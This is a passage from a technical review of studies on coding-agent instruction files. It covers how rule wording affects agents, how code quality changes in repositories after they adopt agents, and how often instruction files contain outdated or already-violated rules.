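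Tang infers that positive instructions are easier to follow than prohibitions, presumably because a prohibition requires the model to suppress a solution it is already inclined to write. The experiment compared rules that went against habit with rules that didn't, and the two sets also covered different subjects, so it didn't test this inference.

The individual failures give the inference little support. Of the 47 failures, 36 came from two rules about styling web pages. One rule required CSS Modules, which keep styles in separate files, and banned Tailwind, a styling library. In 17 of 21 runs, the models broke the positive half of this rule by writing styles directly into the component. They had a reason to, because another rule in the same task required all the code to be in a single file. The other styling rule banned writing styles into the component, and the models broke it in 19 of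 21 runs.

Outside these two rules, the models broke the rules that went against habit in only about 10 of 450 checks. Tang also ran a follow-up in which Claude Opus wrote programs under eight bans on familiar Python tools and techniques. It never broke seven of the bans, but it broke the one on urllib, a library for working with web addresses, in all nine runs. The model handled the network connection without urllib, as required, but then used one of the library's functions to split up an address. Tang lists a replacement for each banned tool, such as os.path in place of pathlib, so even this follow-up didn't test prohibitions without alternatives.

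Writing the rules as terse tags, short phrases or full sentences made no detectable difference. Tang tested the same rules in all three formats, and the models followed 97.2% of them as tags, 96.3% as phrases and 97.0% as sentences. All three versions contained the same mixture of positive instructions and prohibitions.

### The case for prohibitions

Zhang and colleagues first collected 679 rule files from GitHub, of which 486 were CLAUDE.md files and 193 were in an older format for Cursor. They extracted 42,199 rules from these files, then removed duplicates and fragments of under 30 characters and kept at most 200 rules from any one repository, which left 25,532. A language model sorted the remaining rules into six groups, and its labels matched human labels for 87% of a sample of 200 rules.

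| Kind of rule | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the project | where the API key is | 64.9% |
| Behaviour | think step by step | 10.8% |
| Tools and process | run the tests before committing | 8.9% |
| Code style | formatting conventions | 6.5% |
| Architecture | use the repository pattern | 5.8% |
| Safety | do not modify unrelated files | 3.0% |

Architecture makes up a much smaller share here than in the survey by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, which counted files rather than individual rules. A description of a project's components could also be classified here as a fact about the project.

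The experiments used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, and a task counted as solved if the agent's changes passed the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues ran every task three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice. This excluded the very easy and very hard tasks that had weakened Khatri's experiment.

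For their first experiment, they changed only the contents of CLAUDE.md:

| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Good practices chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three randomly chosen files from the collection | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular files with the sentences in random order | 56.9% |
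| CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% |

Random rules did as well as carefully chosen ones, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rule file's content matters less than its presence, because any set of instructions about programming makes the agent work more carefully. The number of rules also made little difference. With anywhere from 0 to 50 rules, the agent solved between 59% and 67% of the tasks on average.

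The evidence about wording comes from a later experiment on 35 tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 rules and classed 5 of them as prohibitions. With all 18 in the file, the agent solved 65.7% of the tasks. They then removed one rule at a time and reran the tasks. They called a rule helpful if removing it lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points, and harmful if removing it raised the rate by more than five.

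| Rule (shortened) | Wording | Change in tasks solved after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features | Prohibition | −7 (−20.0 points) |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | −3 (−8.6 points) |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | −2 (−5.7 points) |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Positive | +3 (+8.6 points) |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Positive | +4 (+11.4 points) |
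| Read the existing tests | Positive | +5 (+14.3 points) |
| Follow the existing code style | Positive | +5 (+14.3 points) |

All three helpful rules were prohibitions, and all four harmful ones were positive instructions. The other 11 rules had no clear effect.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by how often each kind of rule affects the agent's work. An instruction such as "Read the existing tests" adds work to every task, whether or not it helps to fix the bug, while a prohibition such as "Do not refactor unrelated code" matters only when the agent is about to break it. They argue that a capable agent can already program, so it gains little from instructions on how to work and more from limits that keep it from straying from the task.

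They also expect prohibitions to stay useful for longer, because better models will learn good style in training but can't learn there what a particular organisation wants to forbid. This is a good argument for rules that contain local knowledge, but such rules can just as well be positive, such as an instruction to keep the company's tax calculations in a certain folder.

### How well the pattern holds up

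If wording had nothing to do with the effect of a rule, the three prohibitions among the seven rules in the table could still have been the three helpful ones by chance. There are 35 ways to choose three rules out of seven, so the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{\binom{7}{3}} = \frac{1}{35} = 0.029$$

This calculation leaves out the 11 rules without a clear effect. Two of them were prohibitions, one against unrequested documentation and formatting changes and the other against changes to the build or test configuration. The agent solved one more task when either was removed. When Zhang and colleagues compared all 18 rules without a cutoff, the difference between prohibitions and positive instructions was no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13).

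The result also depends on the cutoff of five points. With 35 tasks, each task is worth 2.9 points, so a rule counts as helpful or harmful if removing it changes the total by at least two tasks. At a cutoff of seven points, the ban on modifying unrelated files no longer counts, and p rises to 0.067. At ten points, only four rules remain. They still divide by wording without exception, but with so few rules this would happen by chance one time in four.

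A difference of two tasks is within the normal variation between runs. In another part of the study, the agent attempted the same 35 tasks several times without any rules, and its success rate also varied by two tasks, from 68.6% to 74.3%. All of these results are higher than the 65.7% it achieved with the full set of 18 rules, so the experiment identified "helpful" rules within a set that didn't appear to help overall.

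The ban on unrelated refactoring has the best evidence. The agent solved seven fewer tasks without it, and the reported p-value of 0.016 matches a result of seven tasks lost and none gained. But Zhang and colleagues ran 18 such comparisons, and they acknowledge that this result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

The results for the ban on new dependencies show how noisy the data are. The ban was the second most helpful rule when the researchers removed rules from the full set. But it was among the three worst when they tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent normally solved without rules. With only the ban in place, the agent failed four of those tasks.

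Chance can explain most of this contradiction. When the agent repeated the 17 tasks without any rules, it failed about 12% of them. At that rate, it would fail an average of two tasks under each rule even if the rules had no effect. About 11 of the 18 rules would have two or more failures, and two or three would have at least four. In the experiment, 14 rules had two or more failures, and the three worst had four each.

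A rule's effect may also depend on the other rules in the file. In a test of five pairs of rules, one rule lowered the success rate by 17 points on its own, but adding the other rule in its pair brought the rate back to what it was without rules. If such interactions are real, removing a rule from a set of 18 doesn't show what that rule would do in a different file.

Even the claim that any rules help looks doubtful. The 50.0% for the empty file came from a single run of each task. In the experiment on the number of rules, the agent attempted the same 58 tasks three times without rules and solved 60.3% on average. Two of the seven rule files beat that average, one matched it and four did worse. Zhang and colleagues base their claim on all seven beating the empty file in the first experiment, for which they report p = 0.008. But all seven comparisons used the same run without rules, so a low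 score in that run by chance could have made every file look good. Random rules may have matched chosen ones because neither had much effect, which would fit the small effects that Gloaguen and colleagues found.

Another of their experiments, which compared files containing ten rules of a single kind, showed no sign that prohibitions work better as a group. The agent solved 63.8% of the tasks with rules about tools and process, which are mostly positive, and 60.3% with safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions. The difference is two tasks and not statistically significant, but the safety rules should have done better if wording rules as prohibitions gave them a large advantage.

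The outcome measure matters most for code quality. Each bug fix is judged by whether it passes a set of tests, and a small patch has fewer chances to break something. All three helpful rules keep the change small. If an agent has to fix a bug in a function that already has 30 branches, adding another branch may be the safest way to pass. A ban on unrelated refactoring discourages the agent from simplifying the function, so the ban can raise the score and leave the code degraded. Zhang and colleagues recognise that such a rule might not help on a benchmark that rewards broader changes.

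A rule that protects the code can also look harmful, because following the existing style or preserving backward compatibility takes effort that may not improve the agent's results on the tests for a single bug.

### Why the results are compatible

Rana and Tang measured whether models obey rules, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether the agent solved the task and did not report how often it followed each rule. An agent could follow "read the existing tests" every time and still solve fewer tasks because of the extra work. So positive instructions could be easier to follow while prohibitions still lead to more solved tasks.

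The rules also had different purposes. "Do not modify unrelated files" limits the scope of the work, and the agent can comply by leaving those files alone. "Do not write god classes" targets a design habit, and the agent still has to put the code somewhere without being told where. If prohibitions are weak mainly because they don't give the agent an alternative, they should work well as limits on scope and less well against design habits. The results so far are consistent with this, but none of these experiments tested it. Prohibitions can have some effect on design, since the anti-slop prompt lowered erosion from the start.

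Comparisons between rules can also confuse wording with content. "Follow the existing code style" and "do not install new dependencies" cover different things, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of rewording either one. Zhang and colleagues' set has one pair with similar content, the ban on unrelated refactoring and the positive rule "Make minimal, targeted changes that directly address the issue." The agent solved seven fewer tasks without the ban, even though the positive rule was still in the file, and only one fewer without the positive rule. This is some evidence that the prohibition was more effective, perhaps because it names the particular mistake that the agent tends to make. But the ban also covered unnecessary features, and the agent had both rules in all the other runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

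### What a clean test would need

A clean test would give agents the same rule in both wordings and score the quality of the code. The difficulty is to keep the content the same, because a developer who rewrites a prohibition usually adds information. An experiment could separate the two by using four versions of a rule, as in this invented example:

| | General | With a specific step |
|---|---|---|
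| Prohibition | Do not duplicate existing code. | Do not write a new function until you have searched src/shared/ for one that does the job. |
| Positive instruction | Reuse existing code. | Before you write a new function, search src/shared/ for one that does the job. |

If agents duplicated less code with both rules in the bottom row than with the rules above them, the positive wording would explain the difference. If they duplicated less with both rules in the right-hand column, the added step would matter more. A list of functions more than doubled reuse in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, which gives some reason to expect a larger effect from the added step than from the wording.

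The agent would have to extend its own code over several sessions, as in SlopCodeBench or RepoReuse. The researchers should record whether the agent followed the rule, how much existing code it reused, how much it duplicated and how many tests it passed, because a gain in one measure could hide a loss in another.

The test would also have to be much larger than the experiment with 35 tasks. Suppose one wording leads agents to reuse an existing function 60% of the time and the other 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, the number of opportunities for reuse under each wording would have to be about

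$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

RepoReuse gives an agent roughly 700 opportunities to reuse its own functions. Several come from the same chain of tasks, so they aren't fully independent, but a benchmark of about that size could probably detect a ten-point difference.

### Rewriting a rule against duplication

Developers who write rules now have to choose a wording without such a test. "Do not duplicate code" leaves the agent to work out that it should look for existing code, where to look and what to do with a function that almost fits. A version with a search-then-reuse step settles these points. It is an illustration, not a rule from any of the experiments:

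```
Before you write a new function:

1. Search src/shared/ and the folder you are working in for code that does the same job.
2. If a function fits, call it.
3. If a function almost fits, extend it and check everything that calls it.
4. If nothing fits, write the new function and list your search terms in your summary.
```

The longer rule also makes some violations easier to see. A developer can check the session log to see whether the agent searched before writing a new function, but the log doesn't show whether it failed to think about duplication. Searching still doesn't guarantee reuse, since agents in RepoReuse often rewrote functions they had just read.

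Each step has drawbacks. The agent spends time searching even when there is nothing to find, the kind of extra work that Zhang and colleagues blame for the harm done by positive instructions. A search by name can miss a function that does the same job under a different name. Extending a function that almost fits may also be a mistake, because each extension can add another branch until the function does too many things. A team could limit this with a prohibition, such as "do not add a parameter that only one caller uses". This rule targets a specific mistake, and the numbered steps already tell the agent to write a new function instead.

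## Code quality in real repositories with and without instruction files

Public repositories show what happens to code that developers keep and change for months. In experiments, researchers choose the rules and tasks, and the code is usually discarded when the test ends. Several studies have used a method called difference-in-differences to compare public repositories before and after their developers started using a coding agent. The method takes the change in projects that adopted an agent and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that did not. The result is an estimate of the agent's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

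In two of the three studies of average effects, complexity and warnings rose after projects adopted coding agents. The third found no clear change in architecture. In a fourth study, complexity rose about half as much in projects with committed instruction files or other AI configuration as in projects without them. This is the most encouraging evidence for instruction files from real projects, but the difference may be due to chance, and hardly any of the files existed before the month the project adopted the agent.

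### Average effects of adopting an agent

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that did not but used the same programming languages and had been similarly active. It measured their code every month until August 2025 with SonarQube, a widely used static-analysis program.

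Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. They divided the adopters into 401 "agent-first" repositories, where the agent was the first visible AI tool, and 117 "IDE-first" ones, whose developers had already used a code editor with AI features. These are the estimated effects in both studies:

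| | Cursor | Agents, agent-first | Agents, IDE-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Duplicated-line density | +7.0% (not significant) | +7.9% (not significant) | −0.9% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |

Across both of their groups, Agarwal and colleagues put the rise at about 18% for warnings and 39% for complexity.

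The duplication result is less reassuring than it looks because duplication is measured as a share of the codebase, while warnings and complexity are totals. If a project doubles in size and its duplicated-line density stays at 10%, it has twice as many duplicated lines. SonarQube also usually ignores a repeated block unless it has at least ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would miss many small helper functions that an agent writes a second time.

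The main estimates for Cursor already adjusted for the number of lines, but He and colleagues ran a second analysis that tracked each codebase's size and quality from month to month. In that analysis, growth in the code accounted for most of the rise in warnings and complexity. Apart from that growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%.

The same analysis suggests that complexity slows later work, though the experiments gave conflicting results on this. When complexity or warnings rose in one month, developers added less code in the next. The effect was modest, since complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the extra speed from Cursor.

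The estimates also depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried an alternative that compares each month's adopters with the controls separately, and it gave changes of −10.5% for warnings and −3.8% for complexity, neither significant. They suggest that this method has too little data for each month, or that it adjusts differently for changes in the projects over time. Too little data can't be the whole reason, because the alternative's 95% interval for complexity, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from about −23% to +20% and excludes the main estimate of +41.6%. Because the estimates vary with the method, He and colleagues advise caution about all their quality results. In the study of autonomous agents, complexity in the IDE-first group was already unusually high two months before the agent's first pull request, so something other than the agent may have contributed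 to that rise.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) examines how the parts of a program depend on each other. Larsen and Moghaddam followed 151 Java repositories, 74 of which adopted an agent, for six months before and after adoption. They used a program called Arcan to count four kinds of architectural smell: packages that depend on each other in a circle, packages that depend on less stable ones, components with too many connections in both directions, and oversized packages.

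The number of smells barely changed compared with the control group (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so smells per thousand lines fell by an estimated 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that this isn't an improvement. If a project grows from 100,000 lines with 300 smells to 113,000 lines with 303, its smells per thousand lines fall from 3 to 2.7, although nobody has fixed anything. Structural erosion, the measure in SlopCodeBench, can fall for the same reason.

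The finding of no change is also rather imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in the number of smells runs from about −8% to +11%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, which would reconcile their result with the rise in complexity elsewhere, but they didn't test this. They also studied established Java projects, whereas most of the Cursor adopters used TypeScript, Python or JavaScript.

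### Instruction files among the adopters

The Cursor study is also relevant to instruction files. A developer can use Cursor without leaving any trace in the repository, so He and colleagues searched for Cursor's rule files and configuration folders and used the first commit that touched one as the date of adoption. Every adopter in the study therefore had some committed configuration, and complexity still rose by 41.6%.

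This shows that committing a rule file is not enough to prevent complexity from rising, though it might have risen even more without the rules. He et al. still list carefully written Cursor rules among the possible remedies, alongside regular refactoring and stricter test requirements.

He and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the months after adoption in which someone edited the Cursor files, which they took as a sign of continued use. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in those months. Developers probably edit the files when they are using Cursor heavily, so this result doesn't show that editing the rules made the code worse.

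The IDE-first repositories in the study of autonomous agents are a similar case. Agarwal and colleagues identified them by configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf that predated the agent's first pull request. Complexity rose by 42.9% in this group, slightly more than in the agent-first group. But those files were for the older tool, and the new agent may not have read them.

### Projects with and without committed configuration

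To find out whether configuration makes a difference, researchers need adopters that don't have any. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the repositories from the study of autonomous agents and sorted them by the AI configuration that developers had committed. They used a scale with four levels:

| Level | What the repository contains |
|---|---|
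| 1 | No AI configuration |
| 2 | Rules for agents, tool settings, architecture documents or coding standards |
| 3 | Named agents with set roles, reusable commands, or guides to particular jobs |
| 4 | Workflows that coordinate several agents, or logs of their work |

A program assigns each repository's level by finding files that match the naming conventions of 12 coding tools and sorting them into categories by name and content. The repository gets the highest level for which it has at least one file. To check the program, three people labelled 195 files from 35 repositories without seeing its results. The program matched the human label for 81.7% of the files that could be scored and gave 34 of the 35 repositories the same level as the human labels did.

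Of the 518 repositories that had adopted an agent, nine had disappeared or could not be traced, 236 had no configuration, and 273 had some, including 210 at level 2. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then estimated the effect of adopting an agent separately for repositories with and without configuration, using the same control projects for both.

Their main comparison covers only the agent-first repositories, 214 without configuration and 182 with it. Projects that had used an AI editor before responded differently to agents, and nearly all of them had configuration, so including them would mix the effect of configuration with the effect of earlier editor use. Most of the instruction files in the comparison are probably CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files, because Agarwal and colleagues had placed a repository in the agent-first group only if it never contained configuration for Copilot, Cursor or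 Windsurf.

| Change after adopting an agent | Without configuration | With configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated-line density | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

All of these increases are statistically significant. Complexity rose about half as much in the projects with configuration, even though their developers added more code. The difference also widened during the six months after adoption. Complexity and warnings mostly kept rising in the projects without configuration, while their growth slowed after an initial rise in the projects with it. The result for warnings is weaker because the projects without configuration already had unusually high warnings before adoption.

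Duplication was practically the same with and without configuration, but a separate analysis of all 509 repositories, agent-first and IDE-first together, does show a difference. Duplicated-line density rose by 16.0% without configuration and by 5.9% with it, though the 5.9% rise is not statistically significant. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider this weak support for the idea that written rules keep agents from repeating code.

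The difference more likely comes from the mix of projects. Including the IDE-first repositories adds 91 projects to the group with configuration and only 22 to the group without it. Agarwal and colleagues had found no rise in duplication among IDE-first repositories as a whole (−0.9%), so adding many of them to the group with configuration lowers its average, whether or not their instruction files do anything. Among projects with the same history of AI use, the files made no visible difference to duplication.

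In the combined sample, complexity rose by 54.4% at level 1 and 39.8% at level 2, but did not increase significantly at levels 3 and 4. Those two levels contain only 23 and 40 repositories, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate increase. Duplication, by contrast, rose most at level 4, by 31.4%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suspect that these projects use agents most heavily and accumulate repeated code as a result. They didn't adjust for the number of pull requests that agents submitted, so this remains a guess. It would fit the experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which duplicates built up with each further task.

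### Whether the gap could be due to chance

That both groups' complexity rose significantly doesn't mean that the two increases differ significantly from each other. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not test the difference, but the published figures allow a rough check. They estimated the effects on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient β stands for a change of

$$100 \times (e^{\beta} - 1)\ \text{percent}$$

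For complexity, the coefficient is 0.423 without configuration, with a standard error of 0.118, and 0.236 with it, with a standard error of 0.077. The standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample of projects to another. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them, measured in its own standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{0.423 - 0.236}{\sqrt{0.118^2 + 0.077^2}} = \frac{0.187}{0.141} \approx 1.3$$

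Researchers usually require a value of about 2. If configuration made no difference, about 18% of such studies would still show a gap at least this large. The same calculation gives 0.8 for warnings and 0.1 for duplication.

Relative to where each group started, complexity ended up about 21% higher in the projects without configuration than in those with it. The 95% interval runs from 9% lower to 59% higher, so the data can't rule out a large benefit from configuration, no benefit or a small harm.

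The two estimates aren't independent, because both groups share the same controls. If complexity in the control projects grew unusually slowly by chance, both estimates would be too high by a similar amount, and this error would cancel in the difference. The true value of *z* is therefore probably somewhat higher than 1.3. It would reach the usual threshold if the correlation between the two estimates were about 0.6. The original study matched the agent-first repositories with 606 controls, about three times as many as there are projects in either group. Chance variation among so many controls should be fairly small, so a correlation that high is unlikely. A proper test would need the outcome data for the individual repositories, which come from a dataset that Agarwal and colleagues have released.

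### Other explanations for the gap

Even a statistically significant difference would not show that the instruction files caused it, mainly because of timing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified each repository by its contents in November 2025, when the study period ended, but most of the projects had adopted their agents between April and July. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with configuration, about 7 of 182, had committed any configuration files before the month of adoption. If a project adopted an agent in May and wrote its first instruction file in September, the study counts the months in between as time with configuration.

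They justify the late snapshot with a separate finding from 441 private company repositories, where developers never changed 73.8% of the configuration files after committing them. But a file that rarely changes could still have been added late, so this doesn't show that it existed when developers started using the agent. The finding also may not hold for open-source projects. In the public repositories that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, developers had changed well over half of the instruction files at least once.

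Instruction files added late could distort the comparison in either direction. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams write rules because their code is getting worse, which would put troubled projects in the group with files and make the files look less useful than they are. Equally, a team that copes well with its agent may have the time and interest to write down its practices, while a struggling team does not. The files would then look useful even if no agent followed them.

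Teams that write instruction files may also be more careful in general. Projects with configuration had medians of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, against 55 and 87 for those without. Difference-in-differences removes any constant advantage, such as always having tidier code, but it can't remove a difference in how teams deal with an agent. Suppose an agent submits a change that adds eight nested branches to a function. One maintainer asks for a simpler version, and another merges it because the tests pass. The code of these two projects might have developed in the same way for years and diverged only when the maintainers began reviewing an agent's work.

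Repositories with and without instruction files may also have used different coding agents, and agents differ in the code they write. Some coding tools encourage developers to commit configuration and others don't. Among the company repositories, those that used Copilot were mostly at level 1, while those that used Cursor were mostly at levels 2 and 3. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also had no record of which model produced each change. They accept that projects with configuration may have used better models, and they present their results as a hypothesis for others to test.

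One known difference between the projects counts against this suspicion. Agents had submitted a median of 39 pull requests in the projects with configuration and 23 in the others, so if more agent code means more complexity, the projects with configuration should have done worse.

The study also doesn't cover what the files contain. A CLAUDE.md file with a single line about how to run the tests puts a repository at level 2, and so does a settings file without any written rules. Most files probably contain little about structure. Voria and colleagues examined the instruction files behind thousands of agent commits and found 8,726 direct, concrete instructions. Only 463 (5.3%) were in the categories for quality, architecture and maintenance. Another 42.8% concerned implementation details, which include code style and may include some rules about reuse.

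If instruction files do reduce complexity, they may do it through something other than rules about complexity. For instance, a file that explains where things are could keep an agent from building a clumsy workaround. Perhaps few of the files told agents to look for existing code, which would help explain why they had no effect on duplication. No study of real repositories has yet compared projects with and without such a rule.

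Some projects without committed files may have had rules elsewhere, such as in a developer's personal instruction file or a company wiki. The two groups would then be more alike than they appear, and the comparison would understate any benefit of the files. But even if the files caused the whole gap, complexity in projects with committed files rose by 27% more than in projects without an agent.

### Agent commits after an instruction file changes

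A comparison within the same project would avoid many of these problems, since the team, the code and usually the agent stay the same when someone edits the instruction file. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, describe a study that goes some way towards this. Their paper, from June, is a plan and contains no results. It combines a collection of more than 10,000 commits that changed an instruction file with a large set of commits made by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The part about code quality has these steps:

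1. Classify each change to an instruction file by its purpose, for example to correct a mistake in the file, adapt it to a change in the project, or add new guidance.
2. Collect all the agent's commits between that change and the next one. The agent worked under the same version of the file throughout this period.
3. For each commit, compare the files it touched with their previous versions, and record the change in cyclomatic complexity, number of lines and coupling.
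4. Estimate how many of the commits in each period repaired earlier mistakes, as a sign of how much rework the code needed.
5. Test whether these results differ according to the purpose of the change to the instruction file.

Voria and colleagues plan to measure the structure of the code before and after each of the agent's commits, and to compare the changes that follow different kinds of edits to the instruction file. For example, they could find that agents write simpler code after developers correct a rule than after they add one. They don't plan to compare an agent's commits before a given edit with its commits after it, and their main analysis leaves out commits from before a project had an instruction file. The finished study could therefore show which kinds of edits precede better code, but not whether having or changing the file improves the code. The plan doesn't include a measure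 of duplication.

The same data would allow the more direct comparison, but it would need care because developers often change an instruction file in response to a recent problem. Suppose an agent produces three badly tangled changes in one week, and a developer adds a rule about short functions. The next week's changes will probably be less tangled even if the agent ignores the rule, because such a bad week is unusual. Ghimire and Damian mention an earlier study in which code followed the rules more often after developers had updated them, and part of that improvement could have arisen in the same way. To separate the rule's effect from an ordinary recovery, researchers could use a comparison group of projects that had an equally bad week but didn't change their instruction file.

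## Rules that are outdated or that the code already breaks

The studies of real repositories recorded whether an instruction file existed, but not whether it was accurate. A file can be wrong because the code has changed since someone wrote it, or because the project never had the structure it describes. The agent then has a rule in the file that conflicts with the code around its task. In recent experiments, agents mostly followed the rule, so an outdated rule can make them write worse code than they would without it.

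### How often instruction files are wrong

Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. They looked at two kinds of statement that a program can check. A path claim names a file or folder, such as the folder that holds the request handlers. A dependency rule is an architecture rule about imports, such as "the core layer must not import the command-line interface."

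A program collected path claims from folder diagrams and from text formatted as code that looked like a path. It then checked whether each path existed in the repository in early 2026. Of 41,090 path claims, 2,182 (5.3%) pointed to nothing. Many of these were harmless, such as placeholders or example paths, so Ghimire and Damian reviewed a random sample of 180 and judged 42% of them to be real errors. That gives an estimated error rate of

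$$0.053 \times 0.42 \approx 2.2\%$$

The estimate for README files in the same projects was 3.5%. Developers also kept the paths fairly current. Of the path claims that were correct at first, 2.6% became outdated during a follow-up that typically lasted 1.7 months. Developers fixed 61% of those, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

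*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Treude and Baltes looked for references to functions, files, libraries and other code elements that existed when a developer first committed the instruction file and had since disappeared. Only 1.27% of the individual references seemed outdated, and the affected repositories had a median of one. The share of repositories is much higher because they had about 50 references on average, and a single outdated one was enough for a repository to count. In a manual check of 50 flagged references, 32 were real errors, but the method also missed any reference that a developer added after the first commit. Treude and Baltes therefore don't treat 23.0% as a precise estimate.

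Dependency rules were much less reliable than paths. Ghimire and Damian found and checked them in four steps:

1. A keyword search picked out 1,645 sentences that might restrict dependencies.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 classed 357 of these as dependency rules and translated the checkable ones into lists of folders and forbidden imports.
3. Ghimire compared each translation with the original sentence and the repository. This left 184 rules from 115 projects.
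4. An ordinary program read the import statements in the code as it stood when a developer wrote the rule, and again in early 2026.

The program reported that the code already broke 51 rules on the day they were added to the file. Ghimire and Damian confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. In most of the other cases, the check missed part of the rule's meaning, such as an exception. The true share may be higher, because the program missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that it reported as followed. At the end, the program still found violations of 50 of the 51 rules. The code later broke only four rules that it had followed at first.

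In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. The developers had apparently written down the design they wanted, not the one they had. Some rules say so openly:

| Rule (shortened) | Offending imports when a developer wrote the rule | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it | 132 | 74 |
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs`, `hsml` | 127 | 124 |
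| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| No dependencies on legacy `pkg/og/` | 21 | 21 |

The rule about MUI, a library of interface components, counts as broken at both dates, although the team removed almost half of the imports in between. The typical project was observed for only 67 days, which is short for a migration of that size, so a rule like this may be working. Unchanged counts are harder to interpret, because the migration could be either slow or abandoned.

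Voria and colleagues found many instructions that agents never followed. Violations already in the code may also help explain this, since the study's scripts checked whole files and not just the changed lines.

### New violations in agents' commits

Ghimire and Damian avoided that problem by counting only the forbidden imports that a commit added. They examined 7,480 commits that changed at least one file covered by a rule. Of these, 1,728 showed traces of a coding agent, such as a line naming it as co-author. Five of the agent-assisted commits (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with nine of the other 5,752 (0.16%).

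The difference between agent-assisted and other commits could easily be due to chance, because there were only 14 violations in total. In a comparison within projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, which is compatible with either no difference or a very large one. Ghimire and Damian estimate that a reliable answer would need about 54,000 commits.

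The low rates don't show that agents obeyed the rules, either. Many commits probably gave no reason to add a forbidden import, and there were no commits made without the rule in the same projects for comparison. Some agents also leave no trace, so the other group must include some of their work, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### What agents do when the rule and the code disagree

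Without a written rule, agents copy the code near their task. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol, by having them add a feature to a small web service. Each task left open one choice that didn't affect the test results, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text. With no similar code to copy, the models all preferred the same option, choosing it in 359 of 360 runs. When all the similar code used the other option, they chose that one, also in 359 of 360 runs.

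The location of the examples mattered more than their number. Agents adopted the unusual option in 96% of runs when it appeared in the three files that handled the same kind of record, and in 4% when it appeared in three files for another kind of record. For one choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that listed tasks, but never copied two examples when they were in the neighbouring files. An awkward pattern can therefore spread from a file that agents copy, even if most of the codebase uses a better one.

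A written rule can keep agents from copying the pattern in existing code. In one test, all the existing code used one option and the task asked for the other. When the task stated the rule and said that it took precedence over existing code, agents used the requested option and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs. When the task gave only a code example of that option, they did so in 38. In four open-source repositories, a rule in the instruction file had the same effect in 117 of 120 runs. Without the rule, no agent used the requested option.

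The same obedience does harm when the code is right and the rule is wrong. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested this with ten conventions, such as storing money in whole cents to avoid rounding errors. The existing code used the better form of each. Over 3,385 decisions, agents chose the better form this often:

| Written standard | Better form chosen |
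|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Demands the worse form | 0% |

Agents without a standard copied the good code far less often than the agents in the web-service experiment. This may be because Zhu, Xu and colleagues asked their agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. An outdated standard was still worse than no standard.

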